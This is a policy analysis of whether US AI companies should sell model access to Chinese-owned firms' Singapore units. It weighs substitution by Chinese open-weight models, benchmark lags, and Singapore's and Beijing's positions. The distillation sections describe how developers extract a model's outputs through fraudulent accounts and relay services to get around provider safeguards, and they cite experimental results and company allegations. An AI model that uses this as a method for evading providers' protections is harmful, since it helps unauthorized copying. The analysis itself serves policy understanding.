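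A Singapore unit could pass its parent training data for a rival model, or just better software written faster. The distillation bills address only the training data. Anthropic's rule and a ban like McGuire's would stop both, which is a good reason to prefer them if the worry is Chinese military or industrial strength in general. But they would also block a great deal of work that is harmless if the only concern is copying.

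### Whether China's gain outweighs the lost sales

The last step is to weigh the lost revenue against what China gains from access. Anthropic gave up a few hundred million dollars, and ByteDance alone spends about $1 billion a year with Microsoft. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of China's gain, so supporters of refusal have to argue that even a modest gain in military or AI capability matters more than revenue on that scale. This isn't an unreasonable position for companies that have other customers waiting.

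The most serious objection is that a refused customer may lose very little, because it can use good Chinese models instead. The Decoder suggested in 2025 that Anthropic's rule might have a real impact in China only once American developers could train on far more computing power than Chinese hardware allows. By that reasoning, refusal has more effect when American models are further ahead. In November 2026, ByteDance was still prepared to discuss another $500 million for OpenAI's models, which suggests it did not consider its own models a full substitute.

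Refusal could also drive away customers who have no connection with China. After the June order against Anthropic's models, Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Fortune (2026) that companies and governments would "start reconsidering" how they build on any particular model. That order shut out every foreign customer, so a ban on Chinese-owned firms alone should cause less alarm. It might still worry a Thai manufacturer that has built its software on GPT and is negotiating to sell a majority stake to a Chinese investor.

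A law against these sales would do more to slow China's progress than one company's refusal. When Anthropic refuses Tencent, Tencent can buy from OpenAI or Microsoft, so Anthropic loses the revenue and China loses only whatever advantage Claude has over GPT. Anthropic may still have good reason to keep its own model out of a Chinese military project, but it can't expect to slow China's progress much by acting alone. A law covering every American seller would leave Tencent with Chinese models or concealed access to American ones, but it would also take revenue from companies that, unlike Anthropic, had not chosen to give it up.

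## The case against new federal limits on model access

Opponents of new limits mostly argue that a ban would take customers from American companies without depriving China of much, because a refused buyer could switch to a Chinese model. Few of them have discussed the Singapore sales. Most were objecting to broader restrictions, such as the June order that barred all foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so their arguments apply only partly to a ban on Chinese-owned firms.

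### Switching to a Chinese model

Neil Shah, vice president of research at Counterpoint Research, called the June order "a great move for China" and expected it to spread the use of Chinese open-source models. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group held a similar view, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). He thought foreign companies and governments would look at Chinese models and those of France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere until Washington explained how it would decide which American models to restrict.

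A programmer can usually switch to another provider's model easily. Many providers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the programmer changes the web address, the API key and the model name. Most of the work is checking that the new model does the job.

It can also save money. In June, DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. That comparison overstates the saving, because V4 was only about as good as American models from February and March. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model at 60 per cent of the price of the closed leader, a much smaller saving.

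Usage figures partly support Shah. In one week in June, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that offers models from many developers, came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi, according to Gordon. But the ranking doesn't include companies that buy directly from OpenAI or through Azure, so it is weak evidence about large corporate customers.

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent should find switching easier than anyone, since each has its own model. Yet all three bought American services, presumably to get something their own models lacked, such as better answers or a useful comparison for testing. A ban would take that away, so the substitution argument is good evidence that they would lose less than a customer with no alternative, but not that they would lose nothing.

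### How far behind the open-weight models are

The size of the loss depends on how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, it identified the day a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score.

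On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Anyone can download either model, so a customer refused access could still use an American model if it accepted one about six months behind.

The lag in days is an imperfect measure of the gap in ability. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag grew by a day every day after that, and it will shrink when a better open model appears. A big improvement in the leading model widens the gap in ability but adds no days to the lag. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368, 31 points above Kimi.

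Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. That matters much less for access limits than for judging who leads the race, because a Singapore unit can't buy an unreleased model.

Other measurements give a somewhat longer lag. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its capabilities index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar work. If private tests still show a longer lag, Raschka's figure of three months may understate how far behind Kimi is.

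### What a few months are worth to the buyer

A customer who wants a working product can often ignore a gap of this size. Lazada's shoppers want to know when a parcel will arrive, and models were good enough for that long before Kimi K3.1 Pro. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information addressed the country's needs in a parliamentary reply on 7 July, a few days before news of the sales. It accepted that frontier models help with advanced research and cybersecurity, but said these were "a small proportion of AI demand" and that capable models were already available for most uses (MDDI, 2026).

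The gap between open and closed models starts to matter on longer tasks. Mozilla measures ability by how long a task would take a person. It estimates that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones, and that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Over 4.4 months, that length therefore grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74. When the best closed model can finish 12-hour tasks half the time, the best open one would do the same for tasks of about seven hours. Mozilla, which has long promoted open software, concludes that either kind is adequate for work under eight hours, a slightly higher threshold than its own figures support. Still, most customer service and a good deal of programming consist of much shorter tasks.

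A customer that wants training data, by contrast, needs answers better than those its own model can give. If Baidu's best model is weaker than Kimi, Baidu could run Kimi on its own servers and train on as many of its answers as it liked. Refusing Baidu an American account would not stop it from catching up with Kimi.

Moonshot can't learn from a better open model, because it already makes the best one. It can improve Kimi in other ways, for example by having the model attempt problems with checkable answers and training it on the successes. But if Moonshot wants a stronger teacher model, it needs a closed one. Developers near the frontier value access to American models for the last three months of American progress, so using a Chinese model instead would not help them.

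Supporters of controls also reply that policy partly determines the gap between American and Chinese models. If Chinese developers keep up by copying American models and renting American chips, restricting both should widen the gap, and customers refused American models would have alternatives that fall further behind each year.

Some recent evidence supports this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One unnamed person partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. People familiar with the matter said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

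That evidence is stronger for restricting chips than for restricting model access. Moonshot's estimate concerns computing power alone. The evidence that the distillation safeguards had an effect is one person's account of one delayed model, and American companies applied those safeguards without a new law. Z.ai has also adapted to some extent. That same week it released GLM-5.4, which is built on a smaller existing model, and it says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times its size.

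A shortage of computing capacity can also limit substitution. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies host the model, so a small customer can buy from one of them. A customer as large as ByteDance would need thousands of chips, and the November chip rule makes it harder for ByteDance to rent them outside China. The rule therefore weakens the substitution argument for the biggest buyers.

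### Promoting American AI abroad

President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 to promote exports of the American "AI technology stack", meaning chips, models and the software built on them. The order describes worldwide adoption of American AI as a national interest. By that reasoning, foreign customers who build on American models bring in revenue and are less likely to depend on China. OpenAI makes a similar argument based on democratic values.

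The order is a weak argument for selling to Alibaba, however. It requires the exports it promotes to comply with US export controls, and a sale to a Thai bank would serve its general aim just as well. The same administration later issued the June order and the November rule, so it evidently saw no contradiction between promoting American AI and choosing who gets it. The June order is harder to reconcile with promoting AI exports than the November rule is, because it also shut out buyers like the Thai bank.

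On 1 December, two weeks after Washington restricted chip shipments to Singapore, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the country's cooperation on export rules, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). His remarks concerned data centres and aren't a defence of selling models to Chinese-owned firms.

Technology companies have used the argument about lost markets against earlier controls. In January 2025 Oracle and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, arguing that it would hand foreign business to competitors. MTI's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025) explained that the rule put Singapore in its middle tier with around 150 other countries. The objection was much stronger against a rule that affected most of the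 world than it would be against a ban on firms with Chinese parents.

In July 2026 the industry campaigned against a different proposal, a possible ban on Chinese open-weight models in the United States. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter defending open weights, and Microsoft and OpenAI also signed it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "we really believe in access". Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the companies had commercial reasons for their position. Nvidia, for instance, sells the chips that open models run on.

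Not everyone in that campaign opposes limits on American exports. Keeping Chinese models out of the United States and keeping American models away from Chinese companies are separate policies, and a person can consistently support one and oppose the other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ban on open models protectionist and ineffective, but he wants Washington to limit chip exports to China and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models.

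### Singapore's interest

Singapore wants to host AI companies from both the United States and China. In May 2026 OpenAI committed about $230 million there, part of it for a laboratory that would create 200 jobs, according to Asia Tech Review's *Singapore lands OpenAI, Google and Nvidia*. Chng Kai Fong, a senior official at the digital ministry, said the government's approach included "anchoring global frontier companies here". Chinese companies use Singapore as a first step abroad, and Ang reported that they were offering $150,000 to $273,000 a year for jobs there requiring a doctorate in AI.

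A ban based on a customer's ultimate parent company would make Singapore less useful to those Chinese companies. Tencent could still open an office and hire local engineers, but the engineers could no longer use GPT or Gemini. Some might then leave for a company with better tools.

The salaries also give supporters of a ban some evidence. A company that pays $273,000 for someone with a doctorate in AI may well want that person to work on models rather than on local services, such as answering shoppers' questions in Thai. If so, some Singapore units are closer to their parents' AI research than the sellers' examples of local business suggest.

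Refusing Chinese-owned customers does not seem to make an American company unwelcome in Singapore. Anthropic, which refuses them, opened an office there in October 2026 and signed an agreement with the government on technical exchanges, according to *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026). The digital minister, Josephine Teo, named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies the government would help to expand.

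The Singapore government does not appear to have commented publicly on the July sales. It has stated its policy on foreign export controls, mostly in relation to chips. In April 2026 the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, told parliament that Singapore enforces only its own laws, but expects companies to take other countries' controls into account and does not condone using a connection with Singapore to get around them. His full answer is in MHA's *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026). *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that on 16 November, the day Washington announced its new chip rule, a government spokesperson repeated that Singapore does not condone such evasion.

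By that standard, the Singapore units did nothing wrong by buying openly in July, because American law allowed it. After a ban, a unit that hid its Chinese owner to open an account would be doing what the government says it does not condone.

Singapore also holds that another country may regulate conduct abroad within international law, but infringes Singapore's sovereignty if it enforces its laws there without consent, according to MTI's *Written reply to PQ on protecting Singapore-domiciled companies from foreign regulatory overreach* (2026). A ban on API sales would hardly raise this problem, because Washington would enforce it against OpenAI and Google in the United States. Controls on chips in Singapore raise it more directly, because American officials need permission to inspect them there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November that the government could arrange such checks,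 as it had at Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Tham's *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (2026).

China has already disregarded a company's Singapore registration. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. In April 2026 Beijing ordered the two companies to undo the deal. Ang quotes Sebastian Wiendieck, a lawyer in China, as saying that regulators "looked straight through the Singapore holding structure". It would therefore be awkward for Beijing to complain if Washington did the same to Tencent.

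### Beijing's position

China's government disputes that its companies have done anything that deserves punishment. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's foreign ministry called this "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

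China's commerce ministry gave a fuller answer on 9 September. Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) that a spokesperson called distillation a normal and neutral technique that American companies also use. The spokesperson added that some of those companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, which makes the American complaint a double standard.

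The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, but the American complaint is about distilling models without permission. A company can distil Qwen where Alibaba's licence allows it and still object when Alibaba distils Claude without Anthropic's permission.

The spokesperson also promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. The statement did not mention the Singapore sales, but a ban that Congress justified by the risk of copying would fit that description. Opponents of a ban can therefore argue that China could retaliate against American companies that have nothing to do with AI. A supporter would answer that Beijing makes similar threats about most American controls, and that giving way would let it veto them. Washington has bargained over some controls, including the affiliates rule, and gone ahead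 with others, so the threat would probably affect a ban's timing and its consequences for the United States more than whether one is possible.

Beijing has also considered limits, but the reports from July describe limits on foreigners' use of Chinese models, not on Chinese companies' use of American ones. The commerce ministry had spent a month meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting access to top Chinese systems, including unreleased ones, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026), which cites Reuters. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) adds that the talks covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Alibaba's ban on Claude Code took effect the same week, on 10 July, but that was the company's own decision.

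Such limits would weaken the substitution argument outside China. A Vietnamese company that Washington had cut off might be unable to get the newest Chinese model either, and it is unclear whether Beijing would treat Lazada in Singapore as foreign. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so no general ban on releasing top models was in force by then. A later ban wouldn't remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

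## How much bought access helps Chinese developers copy a model

The possible effect of a ban on sales to Chinese-owned firms depends partly on how much a developer can learn from an American model's answers. Experiments show that a small model can learn a great deal about a narrow subject from such answers. Researchers disagree about how much those answers improve the best Chinese models, which developers can also improve in other ways. Most of the public evidence of copying involves false accounts, and no one appears to have publicly accused a Singapore unit.

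### From prompts to a trained model

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at repairing faulty programs. It collects 500,000 of them, sends them through an API to a stronger model (the teacher), and saves the repaired versions with their explanations. It runs each repaired program and throws away those that still fail. The remaining repairs and explanations, paired with the original faulty programs, are its training set.

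The developer then trains its own model, the student, to predict each answer one token at a time. When the student gives a low probability to the token the teacher wrote, the training software adjusts the student's weights to make that token a little more likely. After many adjustments, the student answers new questions more like the teacher would. Developers call this step supervised fine-tuning.

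Distillation doesn't require the teacher model's weights. In its simpler form, a developer fine-tunes a student model on text the teacher has written. DeepSeek made small versions of its R1 model this way, by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's written reasoning, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). An older form needs more than text, because the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that APIs don't reveal enough for that.

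A teacher model can also help in less obvious ways. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers using American models to invent practice problems, remove errors from training data and grade a student model's attempts. Some of this would look like ordinary office work, since a request to find the mistakes in 200 algebra solutions could also come from a textbook publisher.

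### What experiments have measured

A student model learns more from a teacher model's reasoning steps than from its final answers alone. In one comparison in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a student trained on the reasoning steps scored 57.7 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while one trained only on the final answers scored 5.2 per cent.

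American companies often hide their models' full reasoning and show customers a summary, partly to make copying harder. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on summaries from commercial models still improved a student model with three billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. After training, the student's score on GSM8K rose from 0.76 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, it rose from 1 per cent to between 12 and 16 per cent.

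These gains are large, but the starting score of almost zero suggests that the student could barely produce a usable answer before training. Some of the improvement may have come from learning how to set out a solution. Qwen and Ernie can already do that, so Alibaba and Baidu are unlikely to gain close to fifty points from the same data.

DeepSeek's small versions of R1 better show how much of a strong teacher model's ability a student model can acquire. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares them on MATH, on AIME, a difficult school maths competition, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

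| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to R1 on all three tests, and the smallest kept most of R1's ability only on MATH. Epoch AI estimates that ordinary training would have needed several times as much computing to reach the students' GPQA scores, and far more to reach their MATH scores. This difference suggests that one test is a poor guide to general ability. Epoch roughly estimates that distillation could save a developer "several-fold" on computing over a broad range of tasks. It doubts that this would fully offset having a tenth of a competitor's computing power, as many Chinese developers do, approximately.

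### Why reinforcement learning limits copying

Developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and is trained on its successful attempts. Most of the attempts have to come from the model being trained, so a developer can't buy them from OpenAI.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that most of the benefit of distillation comes early. A model that never solves a problem has no successes to learn from, and a teacher's examples can get it started. Beren thinks the larger gains then come from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek has trained a reasoning model without any such examples, although less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay Chinese experts to write the examples, as American developers do with American experts. Beren's employer, the AI company Zyphra, trains on other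 models' outputs, so Beren knows the method well but also has some interest in playing down complaints about it.

Lambert's *How distillation is used today* similarly argues that a developer entering a new subject, such as research-level physics, might fine-tune on about a million prompts and still have a great deal of work left. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from. If a smaller open-weight model works as well, refusing to sell GPT to Baidu would do little to stop Baidu from distilling.

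Developers can also use a teacher model in the later stages of training. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested a student that could query a stronger model while practising long tasks, without access to that model's weights. When later tested without the teacher, the student averaged 59.8 points for success across five kinds of task. A version that learned only from its own unaided successes scored 52.1, and one that imitated the teacher's replies scored 55.4.

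That is a modest gain from one experiment, but it suggests that answers from an API can do more than get a student model started. A developer could also pay for an American model to grade its student's attempts. Lambert doubts that anyone could afford to use the most expensive models this way at scale, and says that graders are unreliable. CNAS takes the method more seriously, because some work is hard to check without a capable model. For example, a program can easily check a sum, but it can't as easily check whether a large body of code was converted to another programming language without breaking a feature.

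### What Anthropic alleges

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted examples of programming and of Claude using software tools over many steps. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind completed answers.

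Anthropic said it had traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched information attached to other requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details would be good evidence of who sent the requests and why, but Anthropic holds the records and outsiders have not been able to check them.

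It is much weaker evidence of how far the student models improved. Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, but that the larger totals for the other two developers could "meaningfully improve" fine-tuning. Lambert still did not consider distillation crucial to what these developers had achieved.

In a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic described almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic linked the operators to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory and said they had concentrated on software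 engineering and on reasoning through long tasks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Alibaba had not commented on the allegation when the Singapore story appeared in July.

Anthropic later alleged that Alibaba had used such exchanges to distil Claude into its Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). This claim is stronger than the one in the letter because it concerns what Alibaba did with the answers, but it still comes from Anthropic, a competitor of Alibaba.

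### The US government's accusations

In a September advisory, three US agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' AI strategy, CyberScoop reported.

The agencies may have intelligence that Lambert and Beren lack. But Moonshot expects the loss of foreign computing power to slow its releases badly. That would be hard to explain if distillation were the core of its strategy, because a company that mainly copied would probably need fewer chips.

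The joint House report of November reaches a similar but less absolute conclusion. Its Finding 3, in the House Homeland Security Committee's text, is that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". "Much" could mean anything from a third to nine-tenths. The committees received classified briefings and consulted American AI developers, so their finding may partly repeat what Anthropic and OpenAI told them. Finding 3 also states that American firms are helping supply the data that trains Chinese models. If those firms include sellers of human-written data, a ban on API sales wouldn't affect those sellers.

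The same report describes a Zhipu model that could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April model. Anthropic has alleged that Zhipu distilled cyber skills from several leading models while developing GLM-5.3, which came out in August. This is probably the most worrying example of what copying might achieve, but it is also evidence that Zhipu did more than copy. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected companies, so Zhipu probably couldn't query it freely and must have gained some of that skill from weaker models and its own training.

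A White House memorandum from April said that copied models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) quotes the memorandum in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, but argues that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of an earlier Zhipu model, GLM 5.1.

### The GPT-6 Astra report

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most powerful model, in early September 2026. By late October, DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on it to train their latest models, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs*. Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) identifies those models as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, and attributes the story to people with direct knowledge. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot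 had not commented when the Thai news site RYT9 covered the story the next day. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation on 30 September.

DeepSeek released its model on 17 October, about six weeks after Astra came out. That is enough time to collect answers and fine-tune an existing model on them, but hardly enough to build a new one around them. If the report is right, it shows how quickly a developer can train on a new model's answers, but not how much either model improved as a result.

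DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). This supports the argument for a law rather than refusals by individual companies, since a developer who loses access to Claude can try GPT. But OpenAI already blocked mainland China, so the two developers presumably reached Astra through intermediaries, false accounts or foreign companies. No report on the Singapore sales names either of them as a buyer, and a ban on open sales might not have stopped them.

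### Evidence from writing style

A model trained on another model's outputs often picks up its phrasing, and outsiders can test for this. *Frontier models need only one text* asked leading models to identify who had written a text. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed nearly every text from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B to GPT.

The test is too unreliable to connect the Qwen result with OpenAI's sales to Alibaba's Singapore unit. A model can evidently resemble GPT for other reasons, since Fable 5.2 also attributed most texts from Grok 4.7, made by the American company xAI, to GPT. A model also may not resemble Claude even if its developer distilled it from Claude. Fable 5.2 usually recognised the three Qwen releases before Qwen3.8 as Alibaba's, although these are probably the ones that Anthropic says Alibaba distilled from Claude.

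Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to tell which teacher model mattered. According to the same paper, the US agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late to affect it. K3 was released 37 days after Fable 5, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all customers on its fourth day. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in a late round of fine-tuning, as DeepSeek may have done with Astra, but older Claude models would be a likelier source of most of K3's resemblance to Claude.

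### What 28.8 million exchanges would cost

Anthropic's figures for Alibaba work out to an average of 1,152 exchanges per account over the 45 days of the alleged campaign. That is about 26 a day, which one busy programmer might easily send.

Nobody has published the number of tokens. If Claude wrote 1,000 tokens in each exchange, the total would be 28.8 billion. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when estimating the size of the earlier campaigns, a reasonable range for long programming tasks. The costs below use Anthropic's June price for Fable 5 output, $50 per million tokens. Older models probably cost less.

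| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Cost at $50 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.8 billion | $1.44 million |
| 10,000 | 288 billion | $14.4 million |
| 25,000 | 720 billion | $36 million |

The two larger totals probably overstate the cost, because they may include text the customer sent, which providers usually charge less for than the model's replies. Even $36 million is less than two weeks of ByteDance's reported spending with Microsoft. Alibaba could have afforded to buy these answers openly if Anthropic had been willing to sell them.

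A useful training set can be much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's small versions of R1 needed about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. At $50 per million tokens, that would cost $200,000. CNAS cites a higher estimate of 6.4 billion tokens, which would cost $320,000. A start-up could afford either amount. A customer could collect 800,000 answers in 45 days by sending about 18,000 prompts a day, which would be unremarkable for a shopping assistant with customers across Southeast Asia.

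Besides buying a model's answers, a developer has to write good prompts, filter the answers and pay for its own training. Lambert says prompts are often the hardest part to get and that a badly chosen teacher model can make the student model worse.

These prices weaken one of CNAS's main arguments. CNAS reasons that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation unless it was worthwhile, and calls doing so otherwise "a remarkable strategic error". That is persuasive, but at a few million dollars, a company the size of Alibaba might sensibly distil Claude even for a small gain. The number of exchanges is therefore weak evidence of how much Qwen depends on them.

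CNAS also explains why a better estimate is unlikely soon. To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American models' answers. They lack the model's training data and the money for the two runs, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The low price explains why bought answers appeal to companies that are short of chips. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more computing power, because the American provider's chips produce the data.

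### Open accounts and false ones

Anthropic's figures come from customers it had refused to serve. They show that Chinese developers wanted Claude's answers badly enough to evade a ban, but not that a company with an authorized account would use it to copy the model.

An open account would suit a copier in some ways. It is less likely to disappear mid-job, it can handle many requests, and the copier can be confident of getting the model it paid for. But the seller knows the copier's name, and the copier could lose its other uses of the model if caught.

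Chinese developers can also buy access through transfer stations, the relay services that Anthropic is trying to block. CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude on Chinese shopping sites had made more than 50,000 sales. One relay service, CloseAI, claims in its marketing that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are among its clients. Even if that is true, the clients could be a few programmers wanting help with code.

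As long as these routes work, refusing the Singapore units would probably do little to prevent copying. If American companies managed to block the false accounts and relay services, the open sales would matter more, because a legitimate-looking account in Singapore might then be one of the few reliable ways left to collect a teacher model's answers.

The buyers in the July story may also need distillation less than some of their competitors. Interconnected argues that losing it would hurt independent Chinese laboratories most, because the big technology groups have valuable data of their own. Tencent presumably gets plenty from its games and messaging business, and Baidu from its search engine. Anthropic's allegation against Alibaba somewhat weakens this argument, although a company can use distillation heavily because it is cheap, even if it doesn't need it.

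### What is known about the Singapore units

No public evidence shows that a Singapore unit of Alibaba, Baidu or Tencent has distilled an American model. The September advisory named Alibaba but not Baidu or Tencent. That doesn't clear the other two, since the agencies may have named only the cases they could support. The public case for treating all three buyers as copiers therefore rests almost entirely on claims about Alibaba from Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government.

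OpenAI's suspension of Alibaba-affiliated users in June is the closest thing to evidence about the open sales. It proves that OpenAI was suspicious enough to give up some revenue and tell the government, but not that the users were distilling GPT, that they worked for the Singapore unit, or that any Qwen model improved as a result. Even signs that the requests came from Singapore would not show who sent them. CNAS found that software for running transfer stations is unusually common on servers in Singapore and Hong Kong, so a user in Hangzhou could appear to be in Singapore.

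The suspicion has looked somewhat more credible since September because the US agencies also say that Alibaba distilled GPT-5, according to *Frontier models need only one text*. But OpenAI had reported its suspicions to the government months earlier, so the agencies' advisory may partly repeat OpenAI's account.

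## Whether a seller can know its customer and the use

A request that seems to reach OpenAI from Singapore may come from a programmer there or from someone in Hangzhou. A provider can check where a user appears to be and who owns the customer, and can monitor the customer's requests for signs of copying. OpenAI and Google rely mainly on location and behaviour, while Anthropic adds a fixed ownership test.

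### Checking location

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API, and everywhere else counts as unsupported. It may block or suspend an account that uses the API from an unsupported place or offers access to people there. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, in a version from 2025, limit both developers and the users of their products to available regions. Anthropic keeps a similar list in *Where can I access Claude?*

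Payments can also reveal a customer's location. In June 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warned that customers who paid with a method from an unsupported country would be blocked.

A location check doesn't reveal who owns the customer. Tencent's Singapore office passes the check, as OpenAI and Google intend. The check also misses people who hide their location, and Google concedes that sophisticated users can get around it.

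Google's list of supported regions applies to only one way of buying Gemini. Google suggests that people outside those regions try the Gemini API through Vertex AI, its cloud platform. A business with a cloud contract may therefore be able to use Gemini in a place where an individual developer can't.

Location checks also exclude people who pose no risk. A German engineer who spends a week at a factory in Shanghai may lose access to a German company's account. OpenAI's *I'm travelling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT* warns travellers about this and says some users see the error even in supported countries. OpenAI gives no figure for how often this happens.

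### Checking ownership

To check ownership, a seller usually starts with a company register. In Singapore, the regulator sells company profiles that list directors and shareholders, and anyone can buy one. If the main shareholder is another company, the seller has to find that company's records, perhaps in another country, and keep going until it reaches a company that nobody controls.

A seller can fairly easily find out who is behind the buyers in the July story. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are registered in the Cayman Islands, which does not publish shareholder lists, but their shares trade on stock exchanges, so they have to disclose a great deal about themselves. A small private company may disclose almost nothing. Singapore requires most companies to record who controls them, but only the authorities can see those records, so a seller would have to ask the customer.

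The Cayman registrations show why a rule should specify the parent's headquarters. A rule based on registration would treat Tencent as a Caymanian company. A rule based on shareholders' nationality might not treat it as Chinese either, because its largest shareholder is Prosus, a Dutch investment company. Anthropic's policy and the remote computing rule are both based on headquarters, so they would treat Tencent as Chinese.

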